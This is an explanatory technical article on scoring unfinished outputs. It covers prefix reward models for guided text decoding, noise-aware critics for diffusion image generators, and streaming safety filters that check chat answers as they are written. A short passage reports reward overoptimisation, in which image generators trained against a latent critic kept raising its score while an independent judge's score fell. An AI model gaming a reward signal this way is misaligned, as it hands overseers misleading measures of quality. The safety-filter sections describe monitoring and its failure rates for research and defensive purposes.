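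Using a reward model trained on finished answers to score unfinished text can lower accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 1 billion parameters solved 54.0% of the problems without guidance and 45.5% when guided by ARGS.

### Giving prefixes the label of the finished answer

An obvious remedy is to include prefixes in the training data. Rashid and colleagues cut both answers in a preference pair to the same length, label the beginning of the preferred answer as preferred, and train with the Bradley-Terry loss as before. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that, among answers in the dataset, one with the first prefix is preferred to one with the second. They call the resulting decoding method PARGS and prove that it does not reproduce the ideal policy for finished answers. Its next-token probabilities are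 proportional to a ratio of two different policies, each ideal for text of one particular length.

On summaries of Reddit posts, PARGS reached an average reward of 2.36 and ARGS reached 1.57. On HH-RLHF they reached −0.88 and −0.97, with standard errors of 0.19, so there was no clear difference. Best-of-10, which uses the reward model only on finished answers, scored slightly lower than PARGS on the summaries (2.2) but far higher on HH-RLHF (0.17). However, best-of-10 needs more computation. On HH-RLHF, where the reward model was about a twentieth of the language model's size, best-of-10 added nine times the language model's own computation, while PARGS added about half of it.

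*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, proves that inherited labels can favour the wrong prefix even with unlimited training. Suppose the dataset has three comparisons: an excellent answer beats a decent one, and the decent one beats each of two poor ones. The excellent answer and the two poor ones share an opening. This opening beats the decent answer's opening once and loses to it twice, so the model learns that it has a one-in-three chance of winning. The model therefore scores it lower, even though only this opening leads to the excellent answer.

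Whether the lower score is a mistake depends on which policy finishes the text. Avoiding the shared opening is sensible if the policy would usually continue it badly and guidance could do little to help. The more basic weakness is that the one-in-three figure comes from the answers in the dataset, and another policy may complete the opening quite differently.

Xie and colleagues add a filter to the inherited labels. Their method, SP-PRM, works as follows:

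1. Cut each preference pair at several random lengths.
2. Score the two prefixes with a reference reward model trained on full answers, and drop the pair if this model disagrees with the inherited label.
3. Give the remaining pairs more weight the more confident the reference model is.
4. Train on them with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss.

They report improvements of 3.6% to 10.3% in GPT-4 evaluation across dialogue, summarisation and mathematics. GPT-4 rated answers from ARGS with a 3-billion-parameter policy as at least as good as the unguided ones 56.33% of the time. Training on inherited labels without the filter lowered this to 46.00%, and a recipe for scrambled eggs ended in "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." With the filter, the figure was 57.00%. The lower score from inherited labels alone is hard to reconcile with the success of PARGS on summaries, although the two teams used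 different language models, reward models and data.

Best-of-n provides a useful check because it involves no unfinished text. Xie and colleagues also used the SP-PRM model to pick the best of 16 or 64 finished answers on HH-RLHF, and the average reward fell in all four cases:

| Policy | Answers sampled | Average reward, before → after | GPT-4 win-or-tie rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 3.03 → 2.89 | 69.00% → 67.00% |
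| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 3.26 → 3.04 | 71.67% → 77.67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 3.26 → 3.11 | 67.33% → 71.33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64 | 3.50 → 3.24 | 70.33% → 75.00% |

GPT-4 nonetheless preferred the new selections in three of the four. So training on prefixes also changed how the model ranks finished answers, and whether the change is an improvement depends on the judge.

On GSM8K, SP-PRM raised the 1-billion-parameter model's best-of-8 accuracy from 50.5% to 61.0%, a larger gain than it brought to any method that scores prefixes. Better prefix scores cannot explain this gain, because best-of-8 does not use them. The extra training on mathematical data is a more likely cause, and may also explain some of the gains in guided decoding.

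### Predicting how the answer will end

Another approach keeps the full-answer reward model for finished answers and trains a second model to predict its scores from unfinished ones. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the reference policy generates complete answers, the reward model scores them, and a prefix scorer learns to predict the final score from every prefix. Because training minimises the squared error, the best prediction is the average final score over the reference policy's completions of the prefix. A second version can learn from answers that the reference policy did not generate. It trains the value of each prefix towards the average of the values one token later, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities for that token.

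The prefix scorer can guide the choice of each token or choose between blocks of tokens. In the blockwise version, the language model generates K continuations of M tokens each, the system keeps the one the prefix scorer rates highest, and the process repeats. Mudgal and colleagues report that the blockwise version matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* objects that this score is higher for prefix A than for prefix B in the table above, although only B can lead to the best answer. The paper argues that the score should not depend on the reference policy, because that is the policy we are trying to improve.

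The two sides are optimizing different objectives. Mudgal and colleagues weigh the gain in expected reward against the KL divergence one token at a time, assuming the reference policy writes everything after that token. Expected reward is exactly the right score for this objective, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the usual one for whole answers. For whole answers, the formula for V also depends on the reference policy, but through the average of exp(r/β) instead of the average reward.

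FaRMA, the alternative in the later paper, scores a prefix by its best completion. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers and a second loss that pulls the value of each prefix towards the highest value available one token later. The network scores every possible next token in a single pass, so it can find this maximum with little compute. This also makes decoding faster than with ARGS, which evaluates each candidate separately. FaRMA wrote 100 summaries in 5 minutes, while ARGS took 32 minutes.

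FaRMA's average reward on these summaries was 2.05, matching a model trained with PPO, compared with 1.46 for ARGS and 1.15 for Controlled Decoding. The methods ranked in the same order on HH-RLHF. Using the best completion's reward as the target is risky because it ignores how unlikely that completion is. If the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a reward of 6 and otherwise earns 0, FaRMA's target is 6, but the ideal score at β = 1 is almost exactly 0. The highest-scoring of all possible completions is also likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

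Controlled Decoding did worse than ARGS, even though it has a well-defined target and ARGS has none. Rashid and colleagues found the same order in their earlier experiments. In both papers a competing team ran Controlled Decoding and may not have used the best settings, but the results suggest that an error in learning the right target can hurt performance more than starting from a questionable one.

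*Reward-Augmented Decoding* also trains its scorer on every prefix, so the theorem about full-answer models does not apply to it, although Rashid and colleagues mention it alongside ARGS. The scorer is trained to predict the complete text's label from each prefix, with each prefix weighted in proportion to its length. In a 100-token comment, the last prefix counts 100 times as much as the first. The training texts were online comments and reviews, so the score predicts the label of the text as its human writer would have finished it, and the guided language model may continue it differently.

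PPO already trains a value network to make this kind of forecast, using prefixes that the policy itself has written. Developers usually discard this network after training, but *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) proposes using it in a tree search. For each token, the search repeatedly follows promising continuations to a prefix it has not yet examined, evaluates that prefix with the value network, and updates the average values along the path. It then favours the next token it explored most often.

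Using the value network to guide generation raised the success rate of steering text towards positive sentiment by 34 percentage points over sampling from the same PPO policy, and towards negative sentiment by 26 points. Using the same network to choose the best of 50 finished continuations gave little or no improvement. For chatbot answers, guided generation raised the win rate in human evaluations by 5 points. The value network suits only the policy it was trained with, so it cannot simply be reused to steer another model. GRPO does not train a value network, so developers who use it do not have one to guide generation.

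### Scoring single tokens

*GenARM* uses a language model as its reward model and defines an answer's reward as the sum of the log-probabilities that this model gives to the answer's tokens. It trains the reward model on finished answers with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. During decoding, it multiplies the main model's probability for each possible next token by the reward model's probability for that token raised to the power 1/β. One pass through each model gives these probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

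This form does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Xu and colleagues prove that every reward function has an equivalent in this form, differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. The token scores can all be 0 before the last token, as in the example of the useless reward model, only if the model assigns probability 1 to each of those earlier tokens.

However, the proof covers only whole answers, and a reward model that scores those correctly can still give wrong guidance at individual steps. Suppose that the three answers in the table above, with rewards 4, 6 and −6, are the only possible ones, and that the reference policy is equally likely to start with A or B. At β = 1, the ideal policy is 3.7 times as likely to start with B as with A. With a perfectly trained GenARM reward model, which gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward), the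 system is 7.4 times as likely to start with B. This is because the reward model counts the good completion of B in full, although the reference policy would write it only half the time. Real data often contain only two answers per prompt, so how the reward is divided among the tokens also depends heavily on how the network generalises.

GenARM still performs well. On 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred GenARM to ARGS in 65% of comparisons and ARGS in 26%. Against a model trained with DPO, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%, while ARGS won 24% and lost 71%. In a separate test, ARGS often produced gibberish as its answers grew longer. We would expect this if small errors in prefix scores push the text towards increasingly strange prefixes.

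### Stopping at better places

Some researchers defend reward models trained on full answers and blame the mismatch on where others cut the text off to score it. A reward model may reasonably give a low score to text that ends mid-word, regardless of the answer's quality.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model's uncertainty to divide text into segments. The next token is usually easy to predict within a phrase and harder to predict where a new one begins, so the paper's method, CARDS, ends a segment when the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. The reward model scores the text up to that point, and CARDS either keeps the segment or discards it and samples another.

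On HH-RLHF, the reward model was nearly as accurate on these prefixes as on finished answers. Its scores on them also correlated more strongly with the final reward than its scores at fixed intervals. Li and colleagues conclude that a full-answer reward model approximates the value function at such points, and that a separate value function is unnecessary.

The correlation supports a weaker conclusion, because a prefix is part of the finished answer. Its score would correlate to some extent with the finished answer's score even if the reward model judged only the text in front of it. A correct ranking is also not enough for CARDS, which compares each score with a threshold that rises towards a fixed goal, so the prompt offset matters again. If the reward model happens to score every answer to a prompt low, CARDS will repeatedly reject good segments.

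Tests by Xu and colleagues, who developed GenARM, suggest that better break points help but don't solve the whole problem. CARDS won 38% of its comparisons with the DPO model, compared with 24% for ARGS and 48% for GenARM. Li and colleagues measured CARDS as about three times faster than ARGS, but Xu and colleagues measured it as eleven times slower, so speed evidently depends a lot on the implementation.

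The strongest case for scoring at break points comes from image captions. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to prefer complete responses that do not mention objects missing from the image, then applied it at the end of each sentence. The captioning model, LLaVA-1.5, wrote k versions of the next sentence, and the system kept the one that gave the partial caption the highest score. With k = 30, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 15.05% to 4.53%, though the captions also covered fewer of the objects that were present. Choosing among 5 versions of each sentence led to fewer invented objects than choosing among 30 finished captions.

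Captions suit this method unusually well. If a sentence mentions a boat that is not in the picture, later sentences cannot make it accurate, so the score for a partial caption predicts the final score well. Partial scores are less reliable for mathematical solutions, because correct early steps do not guarantee a correct final answer.

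## Image reward models trained on clean pictures and used on noisy ones

An image generator's half-finished output is a whole picture covered in noise. This differs from the first half of a written answer, which will still be there when the answer is complete.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of perhaps 20 to 50 steps. In a common version, a picture at noise level t is

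noisy picture = (1 − t) × clean picture + t × noise,

and t falls from 1 to 0 during generation. An engineer may want to steer the picture along the way, or to train the model on which of its steps helped. Both require a score at a middle step, when the final picture does not exist yet. But image reward models such as HPSv2 learned from people's choices between finished pictures.

### Scoring a one-step prediction

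The common workaround is to predict the final picture and score that. The diffusion model already estimates the noise at every step, so subtracting the whole estimate at once gives a predicted clean picture. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) steers generation with the gradient of this picture's score, and Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL) uses the same gradient to train the generator.

The predicted clean picture is roughly the average of all the clean pictures the noisy one could become, because the denoising model was trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a noisy picture is equally likely to become a cat facing left or a cat facing right, and the reward model would score either one 8. The prediction is a blurred blend of the two cats, which scores 3. The expected score is 8, so the workaround underrates this noisy picture by 5 points and would rank it below one that is certain to become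 a dull picture scoring 5.

The ideal score for a prefix, β log E[exp(r/β)], also applies here if we average over the possible final pictures instead of completions. Both cats score 8, so the ideal score is 8 for any β.

A reward model that scored blurred pictures more accurately would not solve this, because the average of the possible pictures really is a bad picture. Kim (2026) proves in *VaLoP* that with a perfect denoiser, the error in DPS's gradient comes entirely from the part of the reward that is nonlinear across the possible pictures. If the reward were a weighted sum of pixel values, the score of the average would equal the average score, but no useful reward model for cat pictures is linear in this way.

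The error is largest early in generation, when noise is high and many different pictures are still possible, and it vanishes towards the end. Kim found that on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, a DPS step at high noise raised the HPSv2 score less than half as much as one at low noise.

*Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on rankings. The study generated 20 pictures for each of 100 prompts in 35 steps, and compared the ranking of the one-step predictions with that of the final pictures. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69 after 21 steps, 0.52 after 14 and 0.26 after 7. At 0.26, the early scores put about 63% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The early scores also favoured cartoonish pictures, because simple shapes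 with strong edges still look good in a blurred prediction, while pictures that will later gain fine detail look poor.

### Training critics on noisy pictures

Another approach is to train the critic on noisy pictures from the start. In classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol used in 2021, a classifier learns to recognise the subject of a picture at every noise level, and its gradient steers generation towards a chosen subject. If half of the clean pictures that could have produced a noisy input show goldfish, training pushes the classifier's output for "goldfish" towards 50%. This averages the judgements of those pictures instead of the pictures themselves. The result matches the ideal score at β = 1 if the reward is the log probability that the finished picture shows a goldfish.

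Step-by-step Preference Optimization (SPO) applied human preferences to the middle denoising steps in 2024. Its critic takes the noise level as an input, but it started from PickScore, a clean-image reward model, and still scores one-step predictions. Because the critic was inaccurate at high noise, SPO trained the generator only at low and medium noise.

Most image generators work on latents, compressed versions of pictures that a decoder later turns into pixels. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Latent Reward Model (LRM), a critic that scores noisy latents directly, so it doesn't need a predicted picture. The LRM reuses the diffusion model's image network and text encoder, which had already learned to extract features from noisy latents. Its score measures how well the image features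 match the text features.

LRM was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of human choices between generated pictures. The training added equally strong noise to both pictures in a pair, kept the original label and used the Bradley-Terry loss. This resembles giving prefixes the label of the finished answer and has a similar weakness. If people preferred a picture for its fine detail, heavy noise removes that detail, and the other picture may then match the prompt better. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) also found that the preference ranking of noisy pictures doesn't always match that of the final ones.

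Zhang and colleagues therefore filtered the data. Of about 512,000 pairs with a clear winner, they kept the 168,539 in which the winner matched the prompt at least as well as the loser and was at most slightly less attractive, according to automatic scorers. To train a generator, they sampled four possible next latents from the same noisy state and used LRM to pick the best and the worst. If the gap between the two was large enough, they used the pair in a DPO-style loss.

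GenEval checks whether pictures contain the objects, colours, numbers and positions that the prompt specifies. The method raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's GenEval score from 42.6 to 48.4, while SPO lowered it to 40.5. Without the filter, the score reached only 45.7. The larger SDXL rose from 49.4 to 59.3 with the method, compared with 50.5 for SPO and 57.8 for Diffusion-DPO, which trains directly on human preference pairs.

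The gains came mostly from the noisiest steps. When Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only the noisiest quarter of the steps, it scored 48.3 on GenEval, almost as high as when they trained it on all of them. Training on only the cleanest quarter lowered the score to 40.1. They suggest that the early, noisy steps settle the layout and style, while the later ones add texture. If so, one-step predictions are least reliable at the steps that matter most.

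The method also trains 2.5 to 28 times faster than its rivals:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (A100 GPU hours) | SDXL (A100 GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 240 | 2,560 |
| SPO | 80 | 234 |
| Training with LRM | 23 | 92 |

The 28-fold speedup is over Diffusion-DPO, which has no reward model. The speedup over SPO, which also scores middle steps, is 2.5 to 3.5 times. Those figures include the time spent training the critic.

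### Allowing for noise in the comparison

LRM's loss treats a label as equally informative at every noise level. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, changed this in DiNa-LRM, a "diffusion-native" reward model. They assume that each picture's perceived quality is its score plus a random error whose variance grows with the noise level. The probability that people prefer picture 1 is then

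Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(2s²)), with s² = 2t² + 0.01,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score gap of 0.5 predicts a 98% preference at t = 0.1 but only 62% at t = 0.8. This stops the loss from demanding confident judgements about pictures that are nearly all noise.

Liu and colleagues trained DiNa-LRM on about 800,000 comparisons, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the base. It agreed with human preferences in 71.5% of pairs on average across four benchmarks. The SDXL version of LRM reached 61.7%, and HPSv3, a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, reached 74.8%. DiNa-LRM's lead over LRM reflects a newer base model and different data as well as a different loss. The team's own ablation is a fairer test of the noise-dependent variance, and agreement there was 70.7% with a fixed variance. The benefit was larger when the model combined features from three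 noise levels, where the noise-dependent variance gave 72.5% and the fixed variance 70.4%.

All these figures are for finished pictures, to which Liu and colleagues added moderate noise (t = 0.4) before scoring. They designed DiNa-LRM mainly for scoring pictures this way, so its benchmark accuracy doesn't show how well it predicts the final picture from an intermediate step.

DiNa-LRM also assigns the same uncertainty to every picture at a given noise level. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) object in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* that one noisy latent may already show a clear subject while another is still ambiguous. Their critic predicts an additional variance for each latent, and generator training gives more weight to scores with low variance. With the same base model, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 73.5%. On 2,000 pairs, accuracy was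 79.4% overall and 90.1% on the half with the lowest predicted variance, but the training data included those pairs.

Reward models that read noisy latents can still be overoptimised. When Li and colleagues trained a generator against DiNa-LRM, the DiNa-LRM score kept rising after the HPSv3 score had begun to fall. This happened later with their own critic. Liu and colleagues also saw generators add unrequested objects during long training runs.

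### Keeping the clean-image critic

The rival remedy is to give the clean-image critic a better picture to score. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, do this by starting from noise that they already know. Their method, Direct-Align, has four steps:

1. Generate a finished picture.
2. Add a known sample of noise to it.
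3. Let the model remove a small share w of the noise, using its own prediction.
4. Remove the rest by subtracting the known noise, then score the result.

With the formula for noisy pictures above, the critic receives

original picture + w/(1 − t) × (known noise − predicted noise).

Ordinary one-step prediction corresponds to w = t. At t = 0.95, this multiplies the model's error by 19, while setting w = 0.025 multiplies the error by only 0.5. With the smaller w, the critic therefore scores a sharp picture even at high noise. A reconstruction that starts from the left-facing cat is still recognisably that cat and scores close to 8.

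The method avoids the averaging problem by fixing the outcome in advance. Its score reflects how a small change in the model's prediction would affect a picture that already exists. This is useful for training, but it does not help steer a new picture, because there is no finished picture to start from. It also does not estimate which of several noisy pictures will turn out best.

In December 2025, Chen, Hu and colleagues adopted the idea in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* to train at all noise levels. However, their published formula subtracts only the model's predicted noise. This is the ordinary one-step prediction, applied to a picture they noised themselves, and its output would still be blurry at high noise. Their main ablations test a correction for the critic's biases and do not isolate the effect of the reconstruction.

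Shen and colleagues compared Direct-Align and ReFL directly by training FLUX.1-dev with each for 16 GPU hours, using HPSv2.1 as the critic. Direct-Align scored slightly higher on GenEval (0.668 against 0.656) and PickScore (23.03 against 22.98). Human raters judged 3.9% of its pictures excellent overall, compared with 3.1% for ReFL. But the untrained model got 5.3%, so raters found fewer excellent pictures after training with either method. Direct-Align's figure rose to 29.4% only when the team also changed the reward to the difference between scores under a desirable and an undesirable description, such as "realistic photo" and "CG render". Evidently, giving the critic a sharp reconstruction to score does not remove the critic's biases.

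Yu and colleagues keep the one-step prediction and retrain the critic. They score each final picture with the original reward model and fine-tune a copy of it to predict that score from the blurred prediction. In the cat example, the blend's target is now 8. After training on pictures for 5,000 prompts, τ at step 7 rose from 0.26 to 0.41. When they used the predicted scores to discard weak candidates during generation, the final ImageReward score rose from 1.58 to 1.82, but the HPSv2.1 score barely changed. In each case the same reward model chose the final picture and graded it, which becomes a more serious problem in large searches.

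Other researchers use more computation to predict the final picture. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) uses five denoising steps instead of one. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) uses a model trained to jump directly to a final picture. *Diamond Maps* (2026) addresses the original error most directly by sampling several possible final pictures, so that an engineer can average their scores.

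### Costs and direct comparisons

Kim compared one-step scoring with a noisy-latent critic for guiding the same generators. The critic, StitchVM, joins the early layers of the diffusion model to the later layers of a clean-image reward model, and learns to predict a clean picture's score from its noisy version. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv2 as the target:

| Guidance | Seconds per picture | Peak memory (GB) | HPSv2 | GenEval |
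|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | not given | 0.286 | 0.694 |
| One-step prediction (DPS) | 54.5 | 43.9 | 0.361 | 0.711 |
| Noisy-latent critic (StitchVM) | 17.8 | 18.9 | 0.366 | 0.647 |
| VaLoP | 30.4 | 24.6 | 0.382 | 0.726 |

DPS is slow because it computes gradients through the diffusion model, the decoder and the reward model at every step. StitchVM took a third of the time and did slightly better on the target, but its pictures followed the prompts less accurately. On FLUX.1-dev, StitchVM did worse on the target but followed the prompts more accurately, so the clear advantage of the noisy-latent critic in these tests is its speed.

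Kim explains why a critic trained on noisy pictures can also fail at high noise. A very noisy picture reveals little about the final one, so the critic gives it close to the average score of its training pictures. StitchVM was trained on existing datasets with an empty prompt, so that average may be far from the average score of the pictures a particular generator would produce for a particular prompt. VaLoP, Kim's own method, takes a trial step to a state with 60% of the current noise, applies StitchVM there, and calculates how changing the current picture would change that score.

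A latent critic is also limited to one kind of latent, while a clean-image critic can score pictures from any generator. When Zhang and colleagues used the LRM built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to train SDXL, which has a different encoder, the GenEval score fell from 49.4 to 40.9.

*EasyTune* (2026) found that, for generating human motion, scoring noisy motion directly generally worked better than scoring a one-step prediction. On one model it reduced FID, a measure of distance from real data, from 0.194 to 0.132. The paper still recommends one-step scoring for images, on the grounds that noisy images are harder to interpret. This concern is reasonable for a critic trained only on clean pictures, but LRM's results at high noise suggest that it applies much less to a critic built from a diffusion model.

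The evidence is weaker for training image generators. Li and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiNa-LRM raised its HPSv2.1 score from 0.289 to 0.315. The LRM method reached 0.294, and their own method reached 0.338. Their LRM results on two other generators are identical in every digit, which looks like a copying error, so those comparisons are hard to use. Neither they nor Shen and colleagues compared a latent critic with known-noise reconstruction. A fair test would train both critics on the same preferences, use them on the same generator, and have human raters judge the finished pictures.

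## Safety filters trained on complete answers and used while text streams

When a chat product displays text as the model writes it, the safety filter must also evaluate unfinished answers. It repeatedly checks whether the answer should continue, and the user has already read whatever it let through.

Developers usually train these filters as classifiers on complete answers labelled safe or unsafe. Because the labels are absolute, the scores have no offset that varies by prompt, so a fixed threshold makes sense. But checking only complete answers means either making the user wait or retracting text the user has already seen. Some tools, such as ProtectAI's LLM Guard, therefore run an ordinary filter on the text generated so far as if it were a finished answer.

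Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained classifiers on complete answers, then tested them on complete answers and on every prefix of those answers. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 6.7% of the safe answers when it read them whole. When it checked every prefix, it stopped 36.8% of them, even though the team had tuned the number of alarms needed to stop an answer. It also caught 98.4% of the harmful answers, up from 92.3%. Three smaller classifiers wrongly stopped an extra 6 to 19% of safe answers when they checked every prefix.

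### Hundreds of chances for a false alarm

Part of the increase may come from checking so often. Suppose a filter has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each check, and it checks a safe answer 200 times. If the errors are independent, the chance of no alarm is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the filter stops about 18% of safe answers. To stop only 1% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 20,000 checks. If it kept the 0.1% rate but checked only at the end of each sentence, 20 times in all, it would stop about 2%.

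Checks on the same answer are not independent, because each prefix contains the previous one. A phrase that sets off the filter will often keep setting it off for the next several tokens, so false alarms come in runs. If each run lasts 20 checks, a 0.1% rate still means 0.2 false alarms per answer on average, but the filter stops only about 1% of safe answers, instead of the 18% it would stop if checks were independent. A developer therefore can't use the accuracy of single checks alone to predict how many safe answers a filter will stop.

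Requiring several consecutive alarms helps when the errors are isolated. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a filter that checks every token, flags an answer only after two alarms in a row, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team. If errors were independent and affected 0.1% of tokens, this rule would cut the share of safe answers stopped from 18% to about 0.02%. If errors came in runs of 20 tokens, the rule would make no difference, because every run contains two consecutive alarms.

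Waiting for more flagged tokens before stopping an answer also lets more harmful text through. Li and Sheng's own filter, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), stops an answer after k flagged tokens, which need not be consecutive. As k rose from 1 to 10, precision (the share of stopped answers that were harmful) rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall (the share of harmful answers it stopped) fell from about 99% to 91%.

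Training can also discourage isolated alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) averages the filter's scores over a sliding window of tokens and weights the loss toward tokens where the filter is most confident of harm. Training therefore heavily penalizes even one confident mistake in a harmless answer, which matters because in use a single flag blocks the rest of the answer. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that filters that act on the highest token score often react to isolated words. Requiring several segments of text to support the verdict improved detection by 35.55% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

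### Two simple ways to label a prefix

A developer can instead train the filter on prefixes, but every prefix needs a label. The easiest scheme, which PARGS uses for preferences, copies the label of the complete answer to all its prefixes. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that this marks "I" as unsafe if an answer that begins with "I" goes on to give harmful instructions.

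With unlimited data, the conflicting labels would average out, but a long prefix usually occurs only once, so the network can memorise its label. The average would also depend on the share of training answers that are harmful. In Li and Sheng's dataset this is 44%, presumably far higher than in ordinary use.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, tested the scheme with a small detector that reads the internal states of the language model it monitors. They compared it with a method that refines the labels during training:

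1. In the first pass through the data, every prefix gets the final label.
2. After each pass, the method finds where the detector's score rose within each harmful answer.
3. It builds a new target that rises from 0 to 1 at the same places, and gradually replaces the final label with it.

| Labels for prefixes | False alarms | Missed harmful answers | F1, streaming | F1, complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
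| Final label throughout | 137 | 10 | 87.7 | 92.7 |
| Refined during training | 38 | 31 | 93.6 | 93.7 |

F1 combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. The two detectors were almost equally good on complete answers, so copied labels hurt performance almost only in streaming. However, both detectors used a threshold of 0.5, and the one trained on copied labels missed fewer harmful answers. A higher threshold might have removed some of its false alarms. The comparison also covers only one dataset and one random seed.

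The other simple scheme labels prefixes as safe until harmful content appears, and as unsafe from then on. To find that point for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen team had several language models continue each prefix, then ran a full-answer filter, Qwen3Guard-Gen, on the completed answers. If the filter flagged at least 85% of them, a larger language model judged the prefix alone. The first token at which the prefix failed both tests became the boundary.

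The second test keeps the filter from flagging a harmless phrase because of what other models write after it. But it also trains the filter to respond late. "To forge the signature, you first need" contains no usable instructions, so it would probably be labeled safe even if nearly every continuation supplied them. The filter would then likely respond only after the instructions have begun, and the two-alarm rule adds another token of delay.

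Filters trained this way can also react too early. For *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers. Both Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM tended to stop answers before that token. The researchers attribute this to overreacting to keywords. SCM's training labels may encourage this, because they mark every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful.

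### Forecasting where the answer is heading

Kavumba and colleagues train their filter, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful a prefix's likely continuations are on average. This average suits a filter better than the ideal score for guided decoding does, because the filter does not steer the text that follows.

To estimate the average, four language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families each write four continuations of a prefix. A version of Qwen3Guard scores the 16 completed answers, and their mean score becomes the training target for that prefix. If Qwen3Guard rates 12 answers fully harmful and four harmless, the target is 0.75. The complete answer keeps its original label. The prompts and answers come from four public safety datasets.

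The comparison of StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream used an 8-billion-parameter model and the two-alarm rule for each. The timing test used 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the first harmful sentence.

| Measure | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on six sets of answers | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Stopped by the end of the marked sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Stopped later | 2.5% | 2.2% |
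| Never stopped | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False alarms on safe answers with alarming wording | 4.5% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers with about the same rate of false alarms. The evidence that forecasting makes a filter react sooner is weaker. The timing test counts any alarm before the end of the marked sentence as on time, and in 91% of the answers the marked sentence was the first. A filter that flagged every answer at its second token would get a perfect score. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) similarly criticizes existing test data for containing few harmful answers with a long safe opening, which lets a filter do well by reacting to the user's request. The report's benchmark, SingStreamBench, labels successive sentence prefixes to test whether a filter stays silent until harm appears.

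StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream also differ in their base models and training data. The ablations vary how StreamGuard's targets are made but don't include the same model trained with either simple labelling scheme, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from forecasting.

The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. When Llama 3 8B alone wrote them, StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the harmful answers on time and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the safe ones. When Qwen2.5 7B alone wrote them, it stopped 85.9% on time and raised false alarms on 4.4%. The assistant in a real product may behave differently from all of these models. For example, it might continue the sentence about forgery with "the account holder's permission, and then it isn't forgery", but a filter trained on continuations from less careful models could stop it before it reached those words.

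### Checking at the ends of sentences

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions, so their filter checks the answer at the end of each sentence. They trained it on StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 complete and partial conversations built from generated harmful requests and a public safety dataset. Each partial answer is labeled safe, uncertain or unsafe based on what it contains so far. For harmful answers, the team sampled more partial answers that end near the sentence where the harm first appears.

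SentGuard holds each sentence in a buffer until it passes the check, while the language model writes the next one. This removes much of the disadvantage of labels that turn unsafe only when harm appears, because the user never sees the first harmful sentence if the filter recognises the harm by the end of it. A check takes 36 milliseconds, usually less than the model needs to write another sentence. For an average answer of 160 tokens, the checks added 36 milliseconds in total at normal writing speeds, compared with 576 if the model had to pause for each one.

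The following figures are averages over five test sets, calculated from the results that Yu and colleagues give for each:

| Filter | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | Average sentence of first alarm | Safe answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 1.7 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 69.6% | 4.6 | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 77.9% | 3.3 | 18.5% |
| WildGuard | 80.1% | 3.6 | 22.3% |

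The full-answer filters Qwen3Guard-Gen and WildGuard caught harm earlier than Qwen3Guard-Stream but flagged about twice as many safe answers. One of the five test sets comes from StreamSafe, which favours SentGuard, but SentGuard also caught the largest share of harmful answers within two sentences on each of the other four.

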